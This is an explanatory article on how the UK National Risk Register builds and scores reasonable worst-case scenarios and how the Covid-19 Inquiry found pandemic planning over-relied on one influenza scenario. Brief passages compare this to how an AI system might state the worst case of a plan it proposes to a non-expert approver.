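# Reasonable worst-case scenarios in UK government risk planning, and what they teach about presenting the worst case of a plan proposed by an AI

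## What a reasonable worst-case scenario is

A reasonable worst-case scenario describes how badly a given kind of emergency could go, and planners use it to decide how much to prepare. The UK government has one for each major emergency in its plans, including pandemics, river floods, national power cuts and terrorist attacks. Each describes the worst version of the event that officials consider plausible, after ruling out highly unlikely versions. The government publishes most of these scenarios in the National Risk Register, a list of the most serious emergencies it plans for, which first appeared in 2008.

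In the phrase "reasonable worst-case scenario", "reasonable" means that officials excluded the most extreme possibilities before choosing a bad case from the rest. The word is easy to misread as meaning that the scenario is reasonable to expect.

### The official wording

The government's definition has changed little over the years. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), since replaced by a later edition, described the reasonable worst case as "a challenging manifestation of the scenario after highly implausible scenarios are excluded". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a short introduction for newcomers that the government published with its latest register in July 2026, describes the register's scenarios as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

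Under both definitions, officials discard the most extreme scenarios and choose a severe one from the rest, but the definitions differ in how severe it must be. The 2015 wording let officials choose any scenario that would stretch the emergency services, even if a worse one was plausible. The 2026 wording, taken literally, requires them to choose the worst plausible one. It also describes the discarded scenarios as "unlikely" rather than "implausible", which changes the test from what experts can believe to what they think probable.

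It is hard to say how far practice changed along with the wording. Officials were already putting a number on plausibility in a method note for the government's classified risk assessment, an extract of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published. The note sets the plausibility cut-off for most risks at roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. Each risk must also have a "challenging yet plausible" version, a phrase close to the 2015 one. The department concerned must base this version on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, so someone should be able to show where a reasonable worst case came from.

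### Who writes the scenarios

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the UK government, runs the process, but others write most of the scenarios. Each risk has an owner, usually the department that would lead the response, and the owner drafts the scenario with help from scientists, industry and the intelligence agencies. The Department of Health and Social Care, for instance, designed the scenarios for infectious disease. The Cabinet Office sets the common method and challenges the drafts, and panels of outside experts review the risks that cut across several departments.

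The results go into the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. Baroness Hallett (2024) explains in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the inquiry she chairs, that the Cabinet Office kept two classified assessments until it merged them in 2019. One covered domestic emergencies over five years and the other covered wider threats to national security over twenty. The National Risk Register is the public version, and for its first fifteen years it followed the classified work fairly loosely. In 2015, for example, the government grouped terrorist and other malicious attacks into broad categories to avoid revealing how it had rated each one. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, the 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure and content of the classified assessment, with a small number of sensitive items held back.

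The classified assessment used to come out in occasional full editions. Officials now reassess individual risks more regularly, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first public edition to draw on these rolling reassessments. The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is written for "risk and resilience practitioners", meaning emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations with a role in a crisis. Among them are England's 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that prepare risk registers for their own areas. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office said it was not aiming the register at the general public, whom it would reach through simpler campaigns on matters such as severe weather. The reasonable worst-case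 scenario is therefore a tool for trained people, and much of what later went wrong with it happened when other people used it.

### Forecast, scenario and most likely scenario

Suppose heavy rain is falling upstream of a town, and the local flood forecaster announces that the river will burst its banks on Thursday night and flood about forty homes. A trained reader would recognise this as a forecast, a statement of what is expected to happen. By Friday morning everyone will know whether it was right.

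Now suppose that in a dry July the town's emergency planner asks what the town would need if the river flooded the centre for two weeks and cut off the electricity. She is using a scenario, a description of what would happen if stated conditions held. She does not claim that they will hold, so a dry winter would not prove her wrong. Her scenario could still be wrong, for example because the water might be unable to reach the centre, or because the substation stands on a hill and the power might stay on.

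She could also ask which of the possible floods is most likely, and might conclude that it is a day of shallow water in a few streets by the bridge. That is the most likely scenario, which means only that it is more probable than each of the others. If she has sketched ten courses the winter could take, the most likely one may still have no more than a one in five chance of happening, so the "most likely" scenario can be one that will probably not occur.

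The scenarios in the national register are meant for planning. According to the UK government's 2026 guide, the reasonable worst case for river flooding is a two-week event in a large urban area, after which people lose essential services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the register's 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office wrote that the scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The classified assessment, as Hallett quotes it, carried a similar warning. But readers mistook such scenarios for predictions during swine flu in 2009 and again in 2020.

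Part of the reason may be that the register prints something like a forecast beside each scenario. Officials sort the scenarios into likelihood bands. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, a page of the online register, defines likelihood as the percentage chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for deliberate attacks. The percentage therefore applies to the severe version of the event. Someone who read the flooding entry's percentage as the chance of any flood would greatly underestimate how often lesser floods happen.

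The pandemic entry contains both kinds of statement. The UK government's guide describes a pandemic of "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified. In the scenario up to half of the population falls ill, and officials put its likelihood at between 5% and 25%. The share of people who fall ill is part of the scenario, while the likelihood is a judgement about the real world, and it implies at least a 75% chance that no such pandemic will arrive in the next five years. A newspaper could quote both figures correctly and still wrongly report that the government expects half the country to fall ill.

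### Why plan this way

"Effective planning requires looking beyond the most likely outcomes," officials write in the UK government's guide, and the reasonable worst case allows for preparations that are "both proportionate and effective". If the planner in the town by the river prepares for the most likely flood, she will buy sandbags for the streets by the bridge, and they will be almost useless in a much larger flood. If she prepares for the worst flood anyone can imagine, she will spend the town's whole budget on an event that will almost certainly never happen. The reasonable worst case falls between the two, and preparing for it also covers smaller floods, since a town that can cope with two weeks of water in the centre can cope with a day of it by the bridge.

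Officials also use reasonable worst-case scenarios to compare risks. A government with limited money has to decide whether to worry more about floods or cyber attacks. If one department submitted its best case and another its worst, the ranking would reflect how optimistic or pessimistic each department was. The method note that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published gives this as the reason for asking every risk owner for the same type of scenario.

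The scenario also does not have to come true in detail to be useful. The government plans for what it calls common consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, whatever the cause. Generators bought for a flood will also work after a cyber attack on the grid. This is the best defence of planning around one scenario for each risk, and it holds as long as the real event makes roughly the same demands as the imagined one. One of the Inquiry's central questions was whether COVID-19 had done so.

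### Two conditions that readers miss

By definition, a reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out worse versions of the event that officials consider too unlikely to plan for. A reader who takes "worst case" in its everyday sense will treat the scenario's figure as a ceiling. But the UK government's guide says that the share of people who fall ill in a disease X pandemic "could be higher or lower" than 50%, depending on the pathogen. The definition doesn't indicate how much higher, or how quickly the probability falls beyond the cut-off. Two risks could therefore have the same worst case on paper even though one had a far more dangerous tail.

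The other omission is countermeasures, the actions people take to prevent or reduce the harm. Hallett reports that, in the 2019 assessment, officials said the pandemic scenario did not take response measures into account because their effect would depend on the virus and was difficult to predict. The 2014 and 2016 assessments included the same caveat. The 820,000 deaths in the 2019 influenza scenario were thus a figure for a pandemic that the government did little or nothing to stop. A reader who missed the caveat could think the deaths were unavoidable or, if a successful response led to far fewer deaths, conclude that the planners had exaggerated.

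Some reasonable worst cases include countermeasures. The same 2019 assessment had a separate scenario for an emerging infectious disease other than influenza, in which officials assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected) would bring the outbreak under control. Hallett criticises the assessments for not always making such assumptions explicit. The criticism seems right, and it applies beyond pandemics. For example, a reader of the 2026 guide's summary of the river flood cannot tell whether the flood barriers have held. A reader can learn from the label "reasonable worst case" how extreme the event is, but not what people are doing about it, which may be stated only in the small print, or not at all.

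### The Inquiry, and the plan proposed by an AI

Much of what is known about how these scenarios worked in practice comes from the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry with legal powers to compel documents and sworn testimony. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced it in May 2021. It held hearings between June 2023 and March 2026, according to the government's page for the inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024), and will go on publishing reports until 2027. The Module 1 report, published on 18 July 2024, covers the country's preparedness before the pandemic, and in it Hallett recommends that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025), published on 20 November 2025, covers the political decisions that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland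 took between January 2020 and May 2022, when ministers had to decide how to respond to a worst case.

An AI system that proposes a plan and describes its risks runs into the same problem, though this comparison is an inference from how the scenarios work, not a finding of the Inquiry. Suppose a system proposes to move a small firm's customer records to a new supplier over a weekend. The approver, the person who must accept or refuse the plan, is the firm's owner, who is no expert in databases. The system tells her that in the worst case the firm will lose two days of orders. She cannot tell whether two days is the expected loss or the bad end of a range. She also cannot tell whether the system judged permanent loss of the records too unlikely to mention or never assessed it. And if the two-day figure assumes that somebody makes a backup on Friday, and nobody does, the worst case is much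 worse than the one she accepted.

The owner of the firm may have only the one sentence to go on, whereas a planner in a local resilience forum who finds the same gaps in a government scenario is at least trained to read such scenarios and can consult a published method or call a department.

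## How the register chooses and scores its scenarios

The process starts when a department proposes a new risk or a change to an existing entry and writes a case for it, citing evidence. The method note that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, apparently from the 2019 edition of the classified assessment, lists evidence that might count, such as lessons from an emergency or an exercise, new research, or a change in how vulnerable the country is. Several entries in the 2026 register began this way. According to the UK government's guide, officials added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reports of such attacks on the sector.

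### From proposal to scenario

A steering group of officials from several departments, chaired by the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning unit, considers the proposals. A risk has to pass four broad tests. It must count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main UK law on emergency planning, or seriously threaten national security. It must have a credible possibility of happening within two years. It must do enough harm that the government would find it hard to respond. It should not duplicate another entry, because officials want one generic scenario to represent each family of similar events.

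The rule against duplicates lets officials leave out a plausible event when a likelier one has similar effects. This keeps the list shorter for emergency planners, who already have 95 entries to read. But a lot then depends on whether the two events really are alike, and the Inquiry later found that officials had relied too heavily on influenza to represent every pandemic.

Officials keep a list of rejected proposals, called "risks under review". They may have judged a risk too minor to need central government's attention or too specific to assess, or they may have had too little evidence. So an event's absence from the register doesn't show that anyone thinks it unlikely.

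Once the group accepts a risk, drafting and expert review begin. The review panels in the method note cover subjects such as cyber attacks, human welfare, economics and behavioural science. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), officials want reviewers to correct or add to the evidence, identify uncertainty and help resolve inconsistent impact scores. The owner then fills in a spreadsheet on how likely the scenario is and what harm it would do, and Cabinet Office staff turn the answers into scores. Officials used 25,000 pieces of data for the full assessment they finished in autumn 2022.

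Ministers approve the classified assessment. According to an older introduction to it, probably from 2016, the prime minister and a sub-committee of the National Security Council agreed the final version, while the government's chief scientific adviser oversaw the work (Cabinet Office, 2024).

### Who decides what is plausible

The Cabinet Office sets an entry rule of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents and natural hazards. Officials don't give that number in the 2023 register's method chapter or in the 2026 guide, but it is public because the Inquiry published the note containing it. In one place in the note, officials wrongly convert 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) instead of 0.001%. For deliberate attacks they use no number, and instead ask for credible evidence that somebody intends and is able to carry out the attack and that the country is vulnerable to it.

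The 1 in 100,000 rule determines whether a risk gets onto the list, not how severe its scenario should be. The 2016 entry for pandemic influenza, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), shows the difference. Health officials considered a pandemic that would kill more than 10% of the people who fell ill, with deaths in the millions. Bird flu had in some cases killed around half of its human patients, and the officials saw no reason why the death rate from a strain adapted to humans should stay below 10%. Because the recent historical record contains no such pandemic, they put the chance at no more than 1 in 200 over five years.

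That is up to 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the entry threshold. A pandemic this deadly could therefore have met the threshold, but the officials chose a scenario in which 2.5% of patients die and mentioned the deadlier version in a note on the range of outcomes.

The owner of a risk decides how bad its reasonable worst case is, on expert advice. For the pandemic, SPI-M, the health department's group of epidemic modellers, recommended the figure of 750,000 deaths. The published method doesn't specify how extreme the scenario should be, so one department could choose an event with a 1 in 20 chance and another an event with a 1 in 2,000 chance, and both would be following the rules. Readers can see such differences afterwards in the likelihood scores. In the 2023 register, officials rated both a civil nuclear accident and a pandemic as catastrophic, but put the likelihood of the nuclear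 accident below 1% and that of the pandemic at 5% to 25%.

### The likelihood scale

Officials score likelihood from 1 to 5. Each band covers chances about five times as high as the band below it. The top band begins at only 25% because, according to the 2023 register, all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely. The right-hand column below, calculated from the published bands, shows the average interval between events, assuming the chance is the same every year.

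| Score | Chance of the scenario within the assessment period | Average interval, if the period is five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | under 18 years |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 18 to 98 years |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 98 to 500 years |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 500 to 2,500 years |
| 1 | under 0.2% | over 2,500 years |

For accidents and natural hazards, owners estimate the chance from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, then convert the result into a percentage with a yardstick that intelligence analysts use to attach words to probabilities. On that yardstick, 5% to 25% is "highly unlikely". In the 2026 guide, officials describe the pandemic's likelihood, also 5% to 25%, as "High". Both labels are defensible, since 10% is high for a national catastrophe even though it would be low for most other things.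 But a minister's view of the risk would depend heavily on which label they heard.

The length of the period matters as much as the bands. In 2016, health officials judged that a severe influenza pandemic had a 1 in 20 chance over five years and gave it a likelihood score of 4. In the 2019 entry, published as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), they put the chance at 1% to 2% a year and the score fell to 3. They said the drop reflected only the shorter period, not a lower risk. The score rose again in the 2022 assessment, when officials went back to five years. They had also widened the entry from influenza to any new pathogen, so the longer period may explain only part of the rise.

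Officials still assess attacks over two years, because they think malicious threats change faster than natural ones. This makes the scores for attacks harder to compare with those for risks assessed over five years. An attack with a 12% chance over two years scores 4. If the yearly chance held steady, the chance over five years would be about 27%, and it would score 5.

### The impact scale

Officials use a set of indicators to score each of seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5. For deaths, a score of 1 means 1 to 8, 2 means 9 to 40, 3 means 41 to 200, 4 means 201 to 1,000, and 5 means more than 1,000. For economic cost, the scale runs from millions of pounds at 1 to tens of billions at 5.

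The classified sheets show more clearly how the scores add up. The table shows two entries from the 2022 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released as *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024). One is the pandemic, and the other is an outbreak of a new infectious disease that reaches the UK from abroad and infects up to 2,000 people before isolation and contact tracing stop it.

| Kind of impact | Examples of what officials count | Pandemic | Contained outbreak |
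|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | deaths, illness, evacuation | 30 out of 35 | 10 out of 35 |
| Essential services | health care, transport, schools, energy | 35 out of 45 | 17 out of 45 |
| Behavioural | public outrage, changes in behaviour | 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Economic | cost, working hours lost | 5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Security | police, armed forces, borders | 13 out of 20 | 5 out of 20 |
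| International | relations with other countries, displacement of people | 10 out of 25 | 4 out of 25 |
| Environmental | damage to the environment | 0 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
| Total | | 103 out of 145 | 48 out of 145 |
| Overall impact score | | 5 | 4 |

The outbreak has a fatality rate of 25%, so it would kill about 500 people. The pandemic would kill about 840,000, but the two are one point apart on the matrix.

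The scale for deaths has to cover both rail crashes and pandemics, so officials sensibly make each step about five times the one before. But the scale stops too soon, and an event that kills 1,100 people gets the same score as one that kills 840,000. If the scale continued at the same rate, 840,000 deaths would score 9.

The pandemic entry's economic score also stayed at 5 even though the value placed on the deaths and illness rose greatly. In 2014, health officials valued them at £40 billion. Two years later, they used a "social valuation" and arrived at around £2,100 billion for the same 750,000 deaths and the same share of the population ill.

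Scores can also change a lot when officials reassess a risk. In 2023 the failure of water infrastructure, or loss of drinking water, was in the bottom row of the matrix, with an impact score of 1. In 2026 it scores 5, in the same box as the pandemic. According to the guide, further analysis pointed to "much more significant effects on essential services than previously anticipated". A planner relying on the 2023 score would have had no reason to prioritise a water failure.

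### Severe space weather on the matrix

Space weather is the disturbance that eruptions on the Sun cause around the Earth, and a severe episode can disrupt satellites, radio signals and power grids. It is a convenient example of how a scenario is placed on the matrix because nobody can influence how often it happens. In 2023, officials gave it an impact score of 4 and a five-year likelihood of 5% to 25%. It has the same position in 2026, when it is listed as risk 49.

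The likelihood band means that a storm as bad as the scenario should come on average between once every 18 years and once every 98 years. A hundred years of records would then contain between one and six such storms. With so few events, the frequency is hard to estimate, which helps to explain why the band is so wide.

In 2026 the same box also contains accidental disruption of space services (risk 22) and deliberate disruption of UK space systems (risk 64). A planner working out how to run an ambulance service without satellite navigation can sensibly consider all three risks together, because the cause hardly matters. But officials assess the likelihood of a deliberate attack over two years, and a 5% to 25% chance over that period works out at one event every 7 to 40 years. On these figures, an attack is more than twice as likely in any given year as a solar storm in the same part of the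 band, a difference the matrix doesn't show.

A severe solar storm could disrupt satellites and the electricity grid at the same time. Under the method note, officials list such connections as linked risks but score each event on its own. The storm's impact score of 4 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a hospital that lost power and communications on the same afternoon.

### Where 750,000 deaths came from

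The pandemic is the entry whose working the Inquiry has made public in most detail. The sum itself is short. In 2016, health officials assumed that half of the population would fall ill, which they put at 30 million people, and that 2.5% of those would die:

30,000,000 × 0.025 = 750,000

In 2019 officials used a population estimate of 65.6 million. Half of that is 32.8 million, and 2.5% of that half is 820,000. By 2022 the figure was about 840,000, which implies a population of roughly 67 million. Across the three assessments, officials updated only the population and kept the same assumptions about the virus, so the higher figure doesn't show that they had become more worried about the disease.

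The 2.5% fatality rate rests mainly on the influenza pandemic of 1918, which officials believe killed between 2% and 3% of the people who fell ill. The assumption that half the population would fall ill is harder to match to 1918. Officials estimate that 200,000 to 250,000 people died in the UK, which at a fatality rate of 2% to 3% would mean that about 7 to 12.5 million fell ill, far less than half of the population at the time. The scenario therefore combines a fatality rate like that of 1918 with a much wider spread.

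In the 2014 entry, published as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024), officials warned that combining these figures "can be misleading", and that high rates of illness and death were relatively unlikely to occur together. They still kept 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case for national planning, but told local planners to prepare for up to 300,000. An area with 700,000 people was to plan for around 3,000 additional deaths. By 2016 they had added that the local figure was lower because anything worse would require national help.

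The 2019 entry also has three variations on the main scenario, which together show the range much better than the single figure does.

| Version in the 2019 assessment | Share of population ill | Share of the ill who die | Deaths | Stated chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable worst case | 50% | 2.5% | 820,000 | 1% to 2% |
| The same, if antiviral drugs work | 50% | 1% | 328,000 | none given |
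| Moderate, like 1957 and 1968 | 32.5% | 0.2% | 65,600 | 2% |
| Far deadlier virus | 50% | 10% | 3,280,000 | none given |

The figure of 65,600 deaths is wrong. If 32.5% of the population falls ill, that is 21.3 million people, and a 0.2% fatality rate would mean about 42,600 deaths. The printed figure is exactly 0.2% of 32.8 million, the number ill in the worst case, so somebody probably applied the milder fatality rate to the wrong population. The error changes no score, since both figures are far above the 1,000 deaths at which the scale ends, but it suggests that no reviewer redid the multiplication.

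### The chance of a pandemic and the chance of the worst one

Officials also explained how they estimated the chance of the severe pandemic. Of the four influenza pandemics in the previous hundred years (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009), one had been about as deadly as the scenario. One in a hundred years is roughly 1% a year, or 5% over five years, which gives the 1 in 20 in the 2014 and 2016 assessments.

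This estimate covers only part of the scenario, because it counts pandemics in which as many patients died as in 1918, whether or not half of the population also fell ill. Officials believed that the two were unlikely to happen together, so by their own reasoning the full scenario must have been less likely than 1 in 20. They called the difference unquantifiable and left the estimate at 1 in 20.

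They estimated the chance of milder pandemics separately, and in 2016 put it at about three in a hundred years, or 15% over five years. In 2019 they estimated a 3% to 4% annual chance of any influenza pandemic, and 1% to 2% for the worst case. The classified assessment contains two probabilities, and only the smaller one applies to the scenario with 750,000 or 820,000 deaths.

Several documents written for ministers and senior officials blur the likelihood of any pandemic with that of the reasonable worst case. In a letter of April 2018, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), ministers wrote that health specialists thought the next pandemic was "a case of when, not if", and then set out the reasonable worst case as the basis for planning. A health department briefing among the Inquiry's documents ranks pandemic influenza among the most significant risks because of "the likelihood of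 a pandemic occurring" and its impact. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic Influenza* (2023), an overview from about the end of 2019, calls it the government's top risk because of its "high likelihood and potential catastrophic impact", then gives a figure of more than 750,000 deaths. Each statement is defensible alone, but a minister who read them together would naturally attach the high likelihood of any pandemic to the deaths in the worst one.

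A risk's likelihood band can depend on whether the estimate covers any pandemic or only one as severe as the reasonable worst case. At 3% a year, the lower end of the 2019 estimate for any influenza pandemic, the chance of at least one in five years is about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵), well within the 5% to 25% band. If, for illustration, one pandemic in three were as severe as the reasonable worst case, the yearly chance of a severe one would be 1% and the five-year chance about 4.9%, which is one band lower. One of the four pandemics on record was that severe, but with so few to count, the true proportion could easily be one in three or one in ten.

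The effect on the expected number of deaths is larger. Multiplying the 3% by 820,000 gives an average of 24,600 pandemic deaths a year in the UK. If the 3% consists of a 1% chance of the worst case and a 2% chance of the moderate one, with its corrected 42,600 deaths, the average is about 9,050, so confusing the two probabilities makes the risk look 2.7 times as large as it is. A minister who made this mistake would still have been right to put pandemics near the top of the list, because nine thousand deaths a year would justify a great deal of preparation, but he would have had a poor basis for deciding how much to spend or for explaining the risk to anyone else.

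### What the matrix leaves out

The 4.9% in that example is just below the 5% boundary between two bands, and the official estimates are also close to it. In 2019 officials put the chance at 1% to 2% a year, which comes to between 4.9% and 9.6% over five years. If their estimate after COVID-19 was similar, the pandemic is near the bottom of its 5% to 25% band. The published register does not show where in the band the pandemic falls, and officials may have raised their estimate after 2020.

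When the 2023 register came out, GB News reported a "25 per cent chance" of a catastrophic pandemic in the next five years (Walters, 2023, *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic*). The register had given a range of 5 to 25 per cent, and the article treated the top of the range as the estimate. Readers who aren't told where in a range the estimate lies have to choose a figure themselves, and the highest one makes a better headline.

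On the pages for individual risks, officials show uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point. They leave these lines off the combined matrix, which people are most likely to copy into a presentation. In the 2023 edition, they also merged some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plotted each group at the average of its members, so a group of one catastrophic attack and several small ones could appear as a moderate risk. The numbering on the 2026 matrix runs only to 65, for 95 risks, so officials presumably still group some of them.

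The weight that likelihood should carry is disputed. Hallett reports that the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government in 2021 not to let likelihood be the main influence on priorities, because it is hard to assess with confidence across so many different risks.

The largest omission is any outcome worse than the scenario. In the classified sheet of 2016, officials at least extended the pandemic's box on the chart to show a range, and wrote that the impact of the deadliest version was "off the scale". If that version were plotted separately on today's matrix, its millions of deaths would get an impact score of 5, the highest available and the same as the reasonable worst case. Its likelihood, no more than 1 in 200 over five years, would put it two columns further to the left, so it would look less serious than the reasonable worst case despite being four times as deadly.

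## How one scenario came to stand for every pandemic

COVID-19 killed fewer people in the UK than the government had allowed for in its worst-case pandemic scenario, but the plans officials based on that scenario served the country badly. The scenario described influenza, and officials had used it to represent every other kind of pandemic as well.

### From scenario to stockpile

Cabinet Office staff first turned the scenarios into planning assumptions, the figures that organisations must prepare for. For each effect that several risks had in common, they took the largest figure. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 19 June 2023* (2023) gives an example from the 2016 assessment. Industrial accidents, terrorist attacks, floods and public disorder can all cause mass casualties. The worst of those four scenarios had 1,000 casualties, so that became the planning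 assumption.

*Sixth Witness Statement of Sir Christopher Stephen Wormald* (Wormald, 2023) describes how the health department, where Wormald had been the most senior civil servant since 2016, prepared for pandemics. The department received planning assumptions for influenza, and its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Programme used them to decide on stockpiles of medicines, vaccines, protective equipment and hygiene supplies. From 2017, a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which the department chaired jointly with the Cabinet Office, dealt with matters such as social care, staff absence and emergency legislation.

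The Civil Contingencies Act requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess risks and make plans, which they coordinate through local resilience forums. Roger Hargreaves, who led the team that drafted the act, explains in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023) that it contains no duty to respond because such a duty might be impossible to fulfil on the day. The law also already expects public bodies to act reasonably, he says, and a body with a plan would reasonably use it. This arrangement depends heavily on the plan being for roughly the right event.

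Officials then rehearsed the plans. In October 2016 more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, eight local resilience forums and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The exercise began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half of the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths expected. Hallett points out that participants therefore could not practise stopping the virus at the start. According to BBC News (2023), Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that acting on every lesson from Cygnus would not have made the UK's response much better, because the exercise's central assumption about how to respond was wrong.

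### Two scenarios for all infectious disease

Hallett found five flaws in how the UK assessed risk. Officials relied too heavily on a single pandemic scenario, and they planned to cope with the effects of a disease without considering how to prevent its spread. They gave too little weight to how one emergency can set off others, and to long-term problems, such as poor health, that make some people more vulnerable. They did not connect their assessments to strategy, so they gave too little thought to the laboratories, staff and skills the country would need.

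The figures she collected show the reliance on one scenario. Before 2020, the classified assessments contained only two scenarios for human infectious disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for an emerging infectious disease other than influenza.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
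| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019, then, the worst case for influenza was 4,100 times as deadly as the worst case for every other new disease.

Health officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread through several countries in 2002 and 2003. The UK had one confirmed case and no deaths. The 2019 figures imply one death for every ten casualties, which is the fatality rate Wormald gives for SARS. If officials had used the 35% he gives for MERS, a related disease that caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015, 2,000 casualties would have meant 700 deaths. Either way, the death toll would have been tiny compared with influenza's, because it depended much more on how many people caught the disease than on how deadly it was.

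The expert advice behind the scenario was much less definite than its numbers. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the health department, called an outbreak of this kind "likely", but said that it could not estimate likelihood or impact any further. That uncertainty was a good reason to consider several possible impacts. But the method required one scenario, and officials based it on SARS, the outbreak for which they had data. Hallett calls relying on SARS alone a significant error.

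### How the gap opened

Officials had one scenario for an influenza pandemic and another for a different new disease that health workers stop early. They had none for a disease other than influenza that spreads everywhere, which is what reached the UK in January 2020. They had also considered milder pandemics, like those of 1957 and 1968, but only of influenza.

The gap began with the rule that one generic scenario should represent each family of similar events. Influenza came to represent everything on the scale of a pandemic, and SARS every other new disease. This grouping rested on the assumption that outbreaks of any disease other than influenza would stay small.

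Officials then had to decide how bad the emerging disease could reasonably be, and the plausibility cut-off affected their answer. On their 2016 chart, they marked its impact as moderate and added an arrow reaching up to the next level. By 2019 the arrow reached "catastrophic", two levels above the scenario. They evidently thought a catastrophe possible, but they planned with numbers from the "reasonable" worst case, which excluded it. The chart is evidence against the claim, made by some witnesses to the Inquiry, that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Hallett also rejects that claim, because after SARS and MERS a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of a pandemic was foreseeable.

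When lead counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked why an entry with that arrow had only 200 deaths, Wormald said these were the deaths to expect if health workers contained the disease. If containment failed, the disease would become a pandemic, and officials would look to the influenza scenario for its consequences. This is a coherent way to sort diseases, but it means the "worst case" for an emerging disease assumed that containment succeeded.

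In 2016 officials gave influenza and the emerging disease the same likelihood score, so the two differed only in impact. The government expected departments to write specific contingency plans for high-impact risks, and the emerging disease didn't qualify because its impact was scored as moderate. In 2019 officials wrote down their assumption that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. If they were already assuming this in 2016, the reasoning was circular, because they scored the disease as moderate on the assumption that contact tracing would stop it, and the moderate score meant nobody had to plan for tracing on a larger scale.

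Officials repeatedly wrote in the assessments between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national plan for SARS, so readers would have had little reason to worry. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, the government did not produce one, and Hallett was not satisfied that one had ever existed. She did receive interim plans from two health agencies, a 2003 plan for SARS and a 2014 plan for MERS that its owners had marked as internal.

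A disease that escaped containment was supposed to come under the influenza plan, which was based on the premise that nobody could contain a new virus.

### Planning for the deaths

The plan was the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, which the Department of Health published in 2011 and had not updated by 2020. It held that containing a new virus in its country of origin or on arrival in the UK would almost certainly be impossible. The strategy aimed instead to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths over 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks, which would be 35,000 to 52,500 a week.

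Hallett writes that when ministers and officials called the UK well prepared, they meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them. The strategy included voluntary measures such as staying at home when ill, but described them as unlikely to achieve much. It did not mention suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make the number of infections fall. Nobody had worked out beforehand when a lockdown might be justified, or what it would cost.

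Officials had a respectable reason for leaving countermeasures out of the worst case. Wormald explains that one or more of the measures might fail, and planners should know what they would then face. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry he "half" agreed with the criticism. He accepted that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

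Officials also need an estimate without countermeasures to work out how much a countermeasure would save. They made that calculation for antiviral drugs in 2019, but not for contact tracing or keeping people at home. For those measures, they simply planned for the number of deaths estimated if nobody acted.

Officials had repeated warnings about this. Sir Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to plan for handling emergencies, but were less consistent in using it to decide how to prevent them. He raised this twice more with Cabinet Office officials in 2014. In 2017 the steering board for the next assessment agreed that using it to support decisions about prevention was "admirable", as long as this did not make the document less agile.

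### "Ready for flu, ready for anything"

Wormald told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his department's thinking could be summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Officials planned for influenza because it was the most likely and most dangerous pandemic they knew of, and they intended to adapt that plan if something else came. The 2011 strategy had said the same, and had asked for plans flexible enough to cope with more than the reasonable worst case.

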